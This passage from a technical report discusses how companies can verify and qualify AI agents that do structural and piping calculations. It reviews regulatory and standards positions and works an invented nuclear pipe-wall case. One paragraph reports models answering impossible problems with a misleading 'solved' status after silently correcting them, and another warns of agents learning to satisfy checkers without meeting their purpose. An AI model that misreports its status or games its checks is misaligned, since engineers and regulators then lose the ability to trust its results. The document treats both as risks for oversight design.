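Static analysis has a similar limitation. In a small test of older models, the number of rule violations it found gave little idea of whether a program worked. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots for code that complied fully with MISRA C++, a set of rules that excludes risky C++ features. The static analyser was useful, because it found between 13 and 67 violations in each program despite that instruction. But the program with the fewest violations, from DeepSeek, didn't compile, and 12 of the 18 violations in ChatGPT's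 program came from a single line of test data.

**Independent recalculation** is the most practical check for a bracket, and the case for it is strong because many faulty simulations still run. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, the eight best open-weight models produced a simulation that failed to run in 9.9% of tasks. In another 17.1%, the simulation ran but contained a hard-to-detect error in the physics or the motion. The paper suggests comparing simulation models generated independently by people or programs, possibly with different simulation codes.

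Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, prepared the answers to a set of mechanics problems by solving each one with two independent methods, and accepted an answer only if the results agreed to one part in a million. For three of the five families of harder problems, they also checked the results with a third program, OpenSees. A company couldn't check every bracket this thoroughly, but it could test its checker this way once, on a few dozen standard cases.

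In everyday use the tolerance has to be looser, because a simple formula and a finite-element run will never agree exactly. The right tolerance depends on how far the reported stress is below the limit. If the limit is 160 megapascals and the agent reports 142, a tolerance of 10% is reasonable, since a stress 10% higher would be 156. If the agent reports 155, the same tolerance could let through a bracket that is too weak.

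A checker for the bracket agent might combine several simple tests:

| Test | Error it would catch | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every load in the input file with an approved list | The agent enters 4,000 newtons instead of 5,000 | The approved list has no earthquake load |
| Compare the total force at the supports with the total load | The solver never applied one of the loads | The load acts in the wrong place |
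| Compare the material values with the company's library | The agent invents a stiffness | The agent picks the wrong grade of steel from the library |
| Recalculate the stress with the beam formula | Wrong units, or a stress from the wrong part of the output | An error smaller than the tolerance |
| Search every load case for the highest stress | The note quotes a milder load case | Nobody ran the worst case |

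A programmer could write most of these tests in a few days, and a reviewer could read the whole program. The tests would catch many of the errors that a solver accepts, but they would catch a wrong joint only if the approved list also stated how the bracket is held and someone had considered whether that was right.

A checker can confirm that the output conforms to a specification, but not that the specification is right. This limit matters more if AI helps to write the specification, as Driebold expects. Bloomfield had Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form. In 36 of them, or 13%, the meaning changed or was partly lost. One translation dropped the words "internal and external" from a claim about "internal and external non-nominal conditions". A checker using that version would not have tested whether the evidence covered both.

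Bloomfield also had the model translate the logical form back into English, so that a reader could compare it with the original. This exposed most of the serious losses, but it mainly tests whether the two translations are consistent. If the model misunderstands a claim when translating it into logic and repeats the misunderstanding when translating it back, the English can look fine even though the logical form is wrong. The model dates from early 2025, and Bloomfield's logical form was too simple for many of the claims, so the 13% is probably higher than a company would see today. An engineer should still read every formal requirement before a checker uses it.

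The connection between the agent and the checker can also fail. Yang and Wang gave models 30 physically impossible mechanics problems and asked for a status of "solved" or "cannot solve" with each answer. In one problem, a gauge shows the end of a beam moving down by 2.84 millimetres, but the other data imply that it moves up by 3.49 millimetres. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem, and reported "solved". Three recent models failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 combined answers. In 11 of those 12, the model had stated the flaw and answered a corrected version.

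An engineer who read those answers would have noticed the corrections, but a program that read only the status would have passed all 12. In five cases the correction appeared only in the prose. The models had no solver or other tools, and an agent with such tools might behave differently, but any workflow in which one program passes results to the next clearly runs this risk.

When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" on the form and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Claude Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 then solved only 25 of the 30 matching valid problems, down from 29. The results also varied between runs, and Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs with the original form. A company that relies on a status field should therefore test it on both valid and impossible problems, and repeat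 the test whenever the model or the form changes.

An agent trained to pass a check may learn to satisfy it without serving its purpose, and tool standards do not anticipate this. At a minimum, the agent should not be able to edit the checker, the approved list or the tolerance.

The approved list is probably the best place to spend an engineer's time. It might be a single page giving the loads, the supports, the material and the source of each value. An engineer can compare that page with the drawing and look for anything missing, even if the agent has produced five hundred pages of analysis from the list.

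## What regulators and standards committees say about AI-based tools

A company that checks its agent's work against an approved list still needs an authority to accept the arrangement. The binding rules contain little guidance on this because DO-178C, ISO 26262, IEC 61508 and the design-control criterion in Appendix B all predate language-model agents. Regulators and committees have written a good deal about AI since 2024, but mostly in drafts and discussion papers, and mostly about AI that runs inside a product.

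A company has to follow a binding rule. It can comment on a draft rule, but the wording may change before the rule takes effect. A discussion paper mainly shows which approach a regulator tentatively favors.

### EASA's test for tools

EASA's September 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities contains the most direct statement about tools, but it has no legal force. EASA offered it to a conference in Kuala Lumpur as a contribution to international exchange and said it wasn't suggesting others copy one regulatory model unchanged. An applicant can bring the paper to a meeting but can't cite it as an accepted means of compliance.

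EASA's one-paragraph statement concerns AI tools in "approved organisations", which are companies that hold an authority's approval for work such as design or maintenance. EASA wants each field of aviation to apply its own risk-based filter to decide whether a tool needs qualification. As already described, full and independent verification may remove the need for qualification, while relying on the tool without such verification creates it. EASA also says the effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance.

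Risk and reliance can vary separately. A company might rely completely on an agent to size a bracket for a magazine rack, where a failure would be a nuisance. It might rely on the same agent only slightly for an engine mount, because a stress engineer analyzes the mount separately. DO-178C's three criteria account for reliance only when a verification tool replaces other work, so EASA's wording allows finer grades.

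EASA doesn't define "fully" or "independently", and both words matter for the bracket. Suppose a checker compares every load in the solver's input file with the agent's list of load cases and recalculates the stress, but nobody asks whether the list includes a hard landing. On a strict reading, the verification isn't full and the company should qualify the agent. The company can avoid this by having an engineer write the list before the agent starts. The agent then produces only output that a checker can compare or recalculate, so full verification becomes realistic.

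There is a good case for treating a conventional checker written by a different team as independent. The case is much weaker for a second language model because models tend to make the same mistakes, and an authority could reasonably refuse to accept it as an independent check.

Human review might not be an adequate safeguard if the reviewer is tired. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. EASA was writing about AI systems in service, but the question also applies to an engineer with fifty calculations to approve, for whom the week before a deadline could count as abnormal.

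Some of EASA's other suggested questions are easy to turn into preparation for a meeting about an agent:

- What should people not use the system for?
- Does the test evidence cover abnormal and edge cases?
- How will the company notice if performance gets worse?
- Which documents, test results and audit access does the authority need?

The last question is hard for a company that uses a hosted model to answer, because it can't promise access to the vendor's records. EASA also recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges about new uses of AI, which is sensible advice for applicants too while nobody has settled what "fully" means.

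### What EASA's rulemaking covers

Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, divide EASA's programme for 2024 to 2027 into rulemaking, further exploration through a concept paper, and a strand titled "Trustworthy AI tools". EASA therefore treats tools separately, and reading the other two strands as rules for engineering software would be a mistake.

The rulemaking strand has produced a draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. EASA says the draft is meant to set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to aviation mainly through AI that serves as a safety component, such as a camera system that recognises runways. An agent that did the calculations for a bracket two years before the first flight isn't a component of anything on the aircraft,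 so it probably falls outside the Act's main focus in aviation, even if its mistakes are serious.

EASA described the draft's limits to the trade publisher Halldale, whose *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA would at first restrict how critical an AI system can be, and wouldn't let safety-related systems learn while in service. Developers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. They would also have to show that the training, validation and test data sets are independent, have traceable sources and represent the conditions of use.

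A company using a frozen language model could quite easily meet the rule against learning in service, but it would need the vendor's help to meet the data requirements.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. This argument is strong for a system that advises a pilot during an approach, but weaker for a design tool, because engineers can take a week to examine the output before anybody builds the part.

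The draft's exclusions may matter more to tool users than its requirements. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary from a drone-training site, lists four of them:

1. systems that could cause a catastrophic failure
2. systems that learn while operating
3. hybrid AI with a high safety impact
4. AI verification tools without independent human checks.

The third item could cover language models, although the summary is brief and the official wording may be narrower. Waller's slides define hybrid AI as a mixture of techniques, such as machine learning and logical reasoning, and give large language models as a possible example. If the draft uses the same definition, a language model with a high safety impact would be outside its scope.

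The fourth item describes a model that reviews code in place of a person. Exclusion from the draft would leave the company without a route to approval under the new framework, though it isn't necessarily a ban. The company would also need human checks to avoid the exclusion, whereas EASA's September paper calls only for independent verification. A company that has a conventional program check its AI reviewer might pass the test in the paper and still fall under the exclusion.

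Nothing in the draft is final. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the planned year, but the second proposal had not appeared as of September. It would be a natural place for a filter for tools that differs between fields.

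### Trying EASA's levels on a design agent

EASA classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. The first two columns below summarize the levels in its September paper, and the last column applies them to the bracket agent.

| Level | Relationship between AI and user | What the bracket agent would be doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the user and no link to a decision | Indexing old drawings |
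| 1 | AI supports a person's analysis or decision | Suggesting load cases for an engineer to choose from |
| 2 | AI makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight | Choosing loads and running the solver while an engineer watches |
| 3 | AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Finishing fifty calculations overnight |

The levels suit a cockpit, where a person who doesn't step in within a few seconds may be too late, but they are a poor guide to design tools. The agent that works overnight is at level 3, yet an engineer can check all its calculations the next day. The agent at level 1 can still do harm if the engineer doesn't notice that it left out a load case.

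Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of level 2 systems before 2035. That date would make little sense for engineering tools, whatever its merits for aircraft, because companies already use agents that choose loads and run solvers.

The draft's risk assessment has a similar problem. According to 120magl, it expresses the likelihood of a hazard per operating hour. An engineer could estimate that rate for a taxiing system, but a calculation note has no operating hours.

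### Ideas from EASA's concept paper

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It described the paper as the last one planned under its current roadmap (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. It also extends the guidance to level 3.

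EASA's paper isn't binding. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, EASA states that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". The essay also reports that the paper covers language models and would allow off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance.

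This is a notable step beyond DO-330, because EASA seems willing to accept performance evidence in place of some of the development evidence that buyers can't get, at least where a failure would do limited harm. EASA is addressing AI in aviation systems, but a company could reasonably ask for the same treatment for a tool with a modest role.

**Learning assurance** relies on evidence about the training data more than evidence about the code. Developers show that the data is correct, complete and representative, and that the model handles new cases well. A company that trained a small network on its own stress results might be able to show both, but one that buys a general-purpose language model can show only the second, by testing.

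The paper also uses the **operational design domain**, a precise description of the conditions an AI is built to handle, instead of tracing each output to a requirement. For a runway camera, the conditions could be visibility, height and the angle of the sun, all of which instruments can measure. A bracket agent's domain would resemble the intended use in DO-330. A limit such as "steel brackets with up to six bolts" is easy to check, but nobody has a useful way to measure whether a drawing's notes are too confusing.

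**Shadow operations** transfer to tools much better. The AI runs alongside the existing process, and people collect data on its performance without using its output. A company could run its agent this way for a year while engineers continued to do every bracket themselves. If they did 600 routine brackets and the agent got them all right, the company could claim with 95% confidence that its error rate on such work was below about 0.5%. Checking the agent against the engineers' calculations would add almost no cost, since the company needed those calculations anyway. The test requires that the engineers not see the agent's notes before doing their own work and that the model stay the same all year.

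EASA also proposes credit for a net safety benefit. If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could reduce its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. EASA could reasonably extend this credit to tools, for example if a model finds faulty requirements that engineers have missed for years. But one step might not help a company that can't supply development evidence. TQL-1 and TQL-2 both require that evidence, although a step from TQL-4 to TQL-5 would remove the requirement.

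EASA's AI Days in Cologne in September 2026 included a contest for AI projects. Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification and compliance requirements, was one of ten finalists chosen from 50 entries. Conference attendees voted for the winners, so a medal would be good publicity but wouldn't give the product's users any certification credit.

### The FAA

The FAA's main document, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), is a plan for the agency's own work and sets no requirements for applicants. The FAA distinguishes assuring the safety of AI from using AI to improve safety. It intends to proceed in small steps, starting with lower-risk uses, and to work within existing aviation requirements, drawing on industry standards where it can.

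The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. A frozen language model on the company's own computer is learned AI. A hosted model is harder to classify because it changes whenever the vendor replaces it, even if it learns nothing from the company's drawings. Who controls the changes matters more to a tool user than whether the model learns.

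The FAA also warns against personifying AI and wants people to remain responsible. This supports the view that the engineer who ran the agent is the designer and can't also be the independent checker.

The FAA has also issued notices on generative AI, a category that includes language models. Like other FAA notices, these are temporary internal directives. They govern how the agency's own employees use such systems, though their titles could easily mislead an applicant. They neither permit nor forbid an aircraft company to use a language model, and they don't describe what evidence the company would need.

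An applicant in the United States therefore still works with the older rules, which are DO-178C and DO-330 for a tool that helps develop airborne software. For the bracket, the applicant has to satisfy the rule on proof of structure, whichever program or agent did the calculation. The FAA treats its circulars as one acceptable means of compliance among others, so a company may propose another way to justify an AI tool, but it would have to persuade the FAA without a published example to follow.

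### The NRC

The NRC began by looking for places where its existing rules might not fit AI. Southwest Research Institute did the analysis for it, and Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reported what an NRC working group made of the results. The institute found potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides and sorted them into eight categories:

- implied manual actions
- special computations
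- preoperational and initial testing programmes that may omit AI
- habitability conditions under autonomous operation
- periodic testing, monitoring, surveillance and reporting
- software for critical applications
- radiation safety support
- miscellaneous, including training and human factors engineering.

Most of these mainly concern the operation of a plant. "Special computations" and "software for critical applications" are the closest to engineering tools. The institute recommended general guides on software development with AI systems and on AI in special computations. It also proposed guidance on testing and documentation for computations and predictions, which seems close to what a bracket agent would need. These were recommendations to the NRC, and applicants can't use them as guidance.

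"Implied manual actions" may also matter for tools. A guide that calls for an analyst to review a result was probably written for human analysts. If an AI agent does the review, the company can follow the guide's wording without achieving its purpose.

The working group considered nine ways to respond and preferred five: a formal NRC report, a research letter, interim guidance for NRC reviewers, a desk guide for staff, and a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI. The regulatory guide would help applicants most directly, because regulatory guides describe methods that the NRC staff find acceptable. A desk guide might help inspectors without applicants ever seeing it.

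The four less desirable options were to revise the guides one by one, rely on consensus standards for AI, change nothing, or start a new rulemaking. Consensus standards were on this list even though the FAA's roadmap includes a role for such standards. One reason, according to Dennis, is that existing AI standards from professional societies don't readily address the gaps.

The working group recommended that each subject area choose the kind of guidance that suits it, starting with topics where AI will soon affect regulated work, such as online monitoring and cybersecurity. This approach is practical, but it could delay guidance on design calculations for some time, because guidance on monitoring a pump won't cover how to check an agent that sizes the pump's bracket.

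Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the evaluator can easily tell whether an application is complete. Early meetings and draft topical reports have helped. A topical report lets a company ask the NRC to review a method once and then refer to the approval in later applications. For a language-model tool, the company would do better to submit its checking procedure than the model itself, because the procedure can stay the same when the model changes.

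In the meantime, Criterion III and commercial-grade dedication still apply.

### The standards committees

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document. A technical report contains only information. A technical specification can set requirements on a subject that isn't ready for a full international standard. A publicly available specification (PAS) is a provisional document that meets an urgent need. None of these is binding by itself, but a customer, assessor or regulator can ask a company to follow one.

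**ISO/IEC TR 5469**, the 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, is one of the few published documents that gives AI in development its own place. It sorts uses into these levels:

| Usage level | Where the AI is |
|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Inside the safety-related system; A1 if the system can make automated decisions with it, A2 if not |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development; B1 if the function being developed can make automated decisions, B2 if not |
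| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it |

Using an agent to calculate the temperature at which a safety controller shuts down a heater is B1, because the controller acts automatically. If the agent calculates a figure for a display and an operator decides what to do, the use is B2. The distinction depends on the product, so an agent that works alone gets the same level as one whose every step an engineer approves. A company still has to use ISO 26262 or IEC 61508 to decide how much confidence the tool needs.

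TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover class I. They can't fully cover class II, but developers can identify other methods that give enough assurance. For class III, nobody has identified such methods. A language model that reads drawings clearly isn't class I. A company would cite its checks to argue that the model is class II, while an assessor who doubted those checks would argue that the model is class III.

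**ISO/IEC TS 22440** should go further because it will be a technical specification, though Charrier still listed it as a draft in June 2026. Its appendix on AI tools is the text most likely to give companies a common method. The appendix's value will depend partly on whether it sets requirements or only offers advice, which an assessor can disregard. If it is limited to the electrical, electronic and programmable systems that functional-safety standards cover, it will help a company that generates controller code but won't help with the bracket.

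For cars, **ISO/PAS 8800** (2024) covers only AI inside vehicles, so a company with an AI-based tool uses the tool confidence levels (TCLs) in ISO 26262, as NVIDIA did for its requirements reviewer. The second edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, still applies while the committee prepares a third. A company starting a long vehicle programme should keep its failure-by-failure analysis of an AI tool, because that analysis would probably remain more useful than a bare claim of TCL1 if the grading scheme changed.

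Aviation's **ED-324/ARP6983** is a joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE, whose working groups published a statement of concerns about AI in 2021. Charrier gave the end of 2026 as the planned publication date. The standard covers the development and approval of aeronautical products that contain AI, not the qualification of AI tools, although it appears on a slide about the near future of AI-based tooling. A company could borrow its methods for training data and testing, as it could from EASA's concept paper, but would still need DO-330 for the tool.

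### A stricter approach in medicines manufacture

European regulators of medicine manufacturing have proposed much stricter rules. The European Commission's draft Annex 22, released for comment in July 2025, would add AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules. It covers models that stay fixed in use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, models that continue to learn, or whose output can vary for the same input, should not be used in critical GMP applications, meaning those with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

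The draft annex then explicitly excludes generative AI and language models from critical uses. A company could freeze a language model, fix the sampling and the arithmetic, and argue that its output no longer varies. That argument might have worked under the old determinism rule in DO-178B, but the draft annex would still exclude the tool because it is a language model.

The draft allows language models for less critical work if qualified and trained staff take responsibility for checking that the output suits its intended use. Staff could use a model to draft a training document, for example, but not to decide whether a batch of tablets is fit to sell.

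Another provision of the draft that would be useful in engineering is that an AI model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces. This is close to the reason DO-178C gives for tool qualification.

Under the other provision, companies that test a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision should monitor that person's training and performance as they would for any other manual process. An engineering company could do this cheaply by slipping a faulty calculation into the review pile about once a week and recording whether the reviewer finds it.

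The ban makes inspection simpler, because an inspector only has to establish what kind of model the company uses and whether the use is critical. To judge a checking process, an inspector would need to understand the model's likely errors, the checker's limits and how much the two overlap. But the ban also rules out arrangements where the check is much stronger than the model. For example, a conventional program can confirm a sum equally well whether a language model or a chemist proposed the answer.

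A 2026 workshop reopened the question of how far the annex should restrict generative models, so companies shouldn't treat the 2025 wording as settled.

### The positions compared

The table describes any position each document takes on AI-based tools. Several of the documents were written to cover AI inside products, and their entries describe the parts that are useful to someone using AI as a tool.

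| Body and document | Status | Language models | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, September 2026 paper | Discussion paper | No separate rule for tools that use them | Full, independent verification may remove the need for qualification; it need not be by a person |
| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Draft for AI systems | Possibly outside its scope where the safety impact is high | Excludes AI verification tools without independent human checks, according to 120magl |
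| EASA, Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Discussion paper, mainly on AI in aviation systems | In scope; off-the-shelf models only with strict criticality limits, according to mefby | Varies with the AI's level of authority |
| FAA, 2024 roadmap | Plan for the agency's work | No specific route for tools | People keep responsibility |
| NRC, gap analysis | Staff recommendations, September 2025 | No specific rule | Criterion III still requires a check by someone other than the designer |
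| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published, information only | No class of their own | Doesn't affect the usage level |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft in June 2026 | Appendix on AI tools in general | Depends on the final text |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, for AI in vehicles | No specific guidelines for AI tools | Left to ISO 26262, where checks can lower the TCL |
| ISO 26262, third edition | In preparation | Second edition has no class for them | Second edition gives credit for detecting errors |
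| EUROCAE and SAE, ED-324/ARP6983 | Publication planned for the end of 2026, for products containing AI | Not a route for qualifying tools | Left to DO-178C and DO-330 |
| European Commission, draft Annex 22 | Draft from July 2025, under discussion in 2026 | Excluded from critical uses | Required for other uses |

To see the differences, suppose an engineer writes a list of loads, an agent prepares the solver's input from it, and a conventional program checks every value and recalculates the stress, but nobody reads the finished note.

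Under EASA's September test, the company has a good case that the agent doesn't need qualification, provided the program checks everything the agent contributes. The company may have to qualify the program.

The same arrangement is not enough in a US nuclear plant. Criterion III requires verification by "individuals or groups" other than the original designers, and a program does not count as either. A second engineer would have to verify the design, including the list of loads, but could use the program's results to finish much sooner.

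If medicines regulators applied the draft annex to a comparable critical calculation, they would probably reject the arrangement because it contains a language model. The draft makes no exception for output that a separate program has verified, though the company could argue, with some justification, that the model only prepares a file and the program decides whether to accept it.

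## A qualification plan for one pipe-wall calculation

US nuclear rules require a second engineer to verify the design, but the company still has to choose how far to rely on its agent. The invented case below uses a one-line calculation to make the options easy to compare.

A company is replacing 400 lines of safety-related pipe in a nuclear plant. A line is a run of pipe with its own number. The company wants an agent to work out how thick each pipe's wall must be. The formula is

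t = P D / (2 (S + P y)) + A

P is the pressure inside the pipe, D its outside diameter, S the allowable stress, y a coefficient for the material and temperature, and A an allowance for metal the pipe will lose. For one line, P is 10 megapascals, D is 219.1 millimetres, S is 138 megapascals, y is 0.4 and A is 3 millimetres for corrosion.

1. The pressure alone requires 10 × 219.1 / (2 × (138 + 4)), or 7.72 millimetres, rounding up.
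2. The corrosion allowance brings this to 10.72 millimetres.
3. Pipe can leave the mill thinner than its nominal size. EPCLand, a trade site, gives 12.5% as the typical tolerance for seamless steel pipe. Dividing 10.72 by 0.875 gives 12.25 millimetres.
4. Standard walls for this diameter include 8.18, 10.31, 12.70 and 15.09 millimetres, so the company orders 12.70.

In the worst case, this pipe arrives with a wall of 11.11 millimetres and corrodes to 8.11, which is still above 7.72.

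### The formula and the edition

ASME (2001) gives the formula in B31.1, its code for power piping, with two details that the short version omits. The allowable stress must include a reduction if the pipe has a welded seam, so seamless pipe needs none. The value of 0.4 for y applies to ordinary steels up to 482°C, unless the diameter is less than six times the wall thickness. The diameter here is about 20 times the wall thickness, so that exception doesn't apply.

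A nuclear plant may fall under a different code. EPRI's *Application of the New ASME Design Margin* (2009) explains that safety-related piping followed B31.1 until 1969, then B31.7 until 1971, and has followed Section III of ASME's boiler and pressure vessel code since. All three use the same pressure equation. Section III divides safety-related piping into classes, and ASME's *Rules for Construction of Nuclear Facility Components* (2021) merged the rules for Classes 2 and 3 into one subsection.

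The allowable stresses have changed, however. Section III used to limit S for these classes to a quarter of the steel's tensile strength, and addenda in 1999 raised the limit to 1/3.5. Another limit is based on yield strength. If the tensile limit governs, a steel that now has an S of 138 megapascals had about 121 under the older rule. With that lower value, the pressure alone would require a wall 8.79 millimetres thick, and the company would have to order pipe with a 15.09 millimetre wall.

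An agent could use the right formula with the wrong edition of the code and order pipe that is too thin. If its instructions say "use the latest rules", it might use ASME's *Rules for Construction of Nuclear Facility Components* (2023) for a plant whose licence is based on a much older edition. The company should record the edition for each piping line along with the pressure and diameter.

### Leaving out the corrosion allowance

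ASME leaves the size of the corrosion allowance to the designer's judgement, so an agent can't look up the 3 millimetres in the code. Suppose the company's line list gives the figure in a general note on the first page, but the agent reads only the row for its line, finds no allowance there, and sets A to zero.

The agent then calculates 7.72 / 0.875, or 8.82 millimetres, and orders 10.31 millimetre pipe. That pipe could arrive with a wall only 9.02 millimetres thick and corrode to 6.02, well below the required 7.72. The formula allows only about 7.75 megapascals for a 6.02 millimetre wall.

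Nobody would notice the missing allowance at first. If the corrosion proceeds at a steady rate over 40 years, the wall thins to 7.72 millimetres after about 17. Inspectors may find the thinning before then. EPRI's *Recommendations for an Effective Flow-Accelerated Corrosion Program*, written in response to the fatal 1986 pipe rupture at the Surry plant, credits inspection programmes with preventing any injuries from that type of corrosion since. But inspectors can't measure every part of every pipe, and they may choose where to measure on the assumption that the design included the allowance.

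The company could check the agent's order in several ways:

| Check | Outcome for the 10.31 mm pipe |
|---|---|
| Repeat the arithmetic with the agent's inputs | Accepts: 8.82 mm needed, 10.31 mm ordered |
| Confirm that the allowance isn't blank | Accepts: the agent entered 0 |
| Pressure-test the new pipe | Passes: corrosion hasn't started |
| Compare the agent's inputs with the controlled design record | Rejects: 0 mm against 3 mm |
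| Recalculate the worst-case wall from that record | Rejects: 6.02 mm against 7.72 mm |

The controlled design record is the approved set of design data, which only authorised staff can change. The last two checks catch the error because they take the allowance from this record. Both are worth running because comparing the inputs identifies the cause, while recalculating the wall thickness also catches an agent that has the right inputs but picks the wrong standard size.

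The checker should take the line number from the work order. If it took the number from the agent's output and the agent had looked up the wrong line, the checker would use the same wrong entry. The record must also be independent of the agent. If the company had the agent fill it in from the same line list, the record would probably contain zero too. An engineer has to read the general note and approve the value.

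ASME neither requires nor forbids computers in design, but it cautions engineers that they are responsible for all technical assumptions in the programs they use. A zero allowance is one of those assumptions, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

### Three plans for the same task

NQA-1 lets a company verify a program beforehand or verify its results each time. The company could instead have the agent write a short script, then treat the script as conventional software.

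| | Verify the agent beforehand | Verify every result | Freeze a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Size straight, seamless steel pipe up to 20 MPa from the line list and drawings | Propose a wall thickness, which nobody uses until a check accepts it | The agent drafts code; the script sizes the pipe from the design record |
| Evidence | Dedication, with a long test on representative lines | An independent calculation for each line | Code review and tests of the script |
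| Records | Test file; model version, prompt, inputs and log for every run | The same run records, plus each check | Script, reviews and tests; inputs, output and script version for each line |
| Cost as lines multiply | Very high at first, then low | Low at first, then rises with every line | Moderate at first, then low |
| After a model update | Test the new version before using it | Keep checking, and watch whether rejections increase | Nothing, until someone uses the new model to change the script |

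**Verifying the agent beforehand** means putting it through commercial-grade dedication. To rule out an error rate above 0.1%, the agent would have to size 2,995 lines without a mistake. The agent is more useful when the design data is scattered across drawings and notes, so engineers would have to read those documents to prepare the reference answers. At 20 minutes a line, this would take about 1,000 hours. If the data were in a database, a short program could prepare the answers in seconds, but then the company wouldn't need the agent to size its pipes.

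EPRI says that its guidance applies again when a dedicated program is revised, such as by a software update. The company therefore shouldn't use a new model to size pipe until it has repeated the tests.

**Verifying every result** avoids dedication. An engineer could take the pipe's values from the design record and work out the wall thickness on a calculator. If the company automates this check, it will have written a program that can size the pipe without the agent, because checking a simple formula takes practically the same program as calculating it.

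**The frozen script** starts from that observation. The agent writes perhaps twenty lines of code, and once the company has accepted them, the language model has no further part in the calculations. The script would:

1. take the line number from the work order and the values from the design record
2. stop if a value is missing or outside its permitted range
3. calculate the minimum wall, including the allowance
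4. divide by 0.875 and choose the next standard size
5. subtract the tolerance and the corrosion again, and confirm that enough wall remains
6. print the inputs, their sources, the result and the script's version.

### Accepting the script

A short script still has to meet the nuclear software rules. Small "utility" calculations have their own column in EFCOG's audit worksheet, but the questions are the same as for larger programs that a company develops. The documents can be short, though, and NQA-1 allows the company to combine them.

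An engineer first writes down what the script must do, which operating system it will run on and which inputs it will take. The description of the calculation can be part of the program listing. A second engineer, not the one who instructed the agent, then reviews the code.

The second engineer also works out the expected test results by hand. NQA-1 requires acceptance tests to cover abnormal conditions and to show that the program doesn't perform harmful unintended functions. A useful set might include these:

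| Test | Correct response | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The line described above | 10.72 mm minimum, 12.70 mm pipe | The code omits the allowance |
| The same line with no allowance entered | Stop with a message | The code treats a blank as zero |
| The same line at 10.65 MPa | 15.09 mm pipe | The code adds 12.5% instead of dividing by 0.875 |
| A pressure of 10,000 | Stop with a message | Someone entered kilopascals |
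| A 26.7 mm pipe at 20 MPa, with the same steel and allowance | Stop with a message | The code uses 0.4 for y where the diameter is less than six times the wall |

The third test shows why the engineer has to choose the test pressures carefully. At 10 megapascals, wrongly adding 12.5% gives 12.06 millimetres instead of the correct 12.25, but both lead to 12.70 millimetre pipe. At 10.65 megapascals, the wrong method gives 12.60, which still leads to 12.70 millimetre pipe, while the correct method gives 12.81, which requires 15.09. A reviewer who compared only the ordered sizes could run many tests without finding the mistake.

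After the tests, the company gives the script a version number, restricts who can change it, and tests it again after any change.

NQA-1 also has a rule for software development tools. The company must evaluate and test them, and must keep them under configuration control if they affect the program's performance. An auditor could argue that this includes the language model, since it wrote the code. The company could reply that the model did a programmer's job, and that engineers then reviewed and tested every line. This is a good answer for twenty lines of code, but it gets weaker as the script grows, because the reviewers eventually can't follow all of it.

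The script has a drawback too. If it were written without the allowance, it would omit it on all 400 lines, whereas an agent might omit it on one line in a hundred. But the first test in the table would reveal the script's fault before anyone ordered any pipe. An agent could pass the same test and still omit the allowance on the next line.

### What the plans cost

The figures below, like the pipe, are invented. In every plan, a second engineer spends 10 minutes per line verifying the inputs and method, as Criterion III still requires. The independent calculation in the second plan takes another 20 minutes per line. Beforehand, verifying the agent takes 1,000 hours, setting up the checks on every result takes 20, and preparing the script takes 60.

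| Number of lines | Verify the agent | Verify every result | Freeze a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,002 hours | 25 hours | 62 hours |
| 400 | 1,067 hours | 220 hours | 127 hours |
| 4,000 | 1,667 hours | 2,020 hours | 727 hours |

Verifying every result takes the least work below about 120 lines, and the script takes the least above that. Verifying the agent always takes more work than the script, because it requires more at the start and leaves the second engineer just as much to do. Model updates would increase the difference.

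The comparison assumes that the values are already in the design record. If they are spread across old drawings, someone has to collect them before the script can run. An agent could do this and list the source of each value for an engineer to verify and approve, and the script would then run the calculation. This combines the second and third plans and is probably the best arrangement for this company.

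### Records to keep

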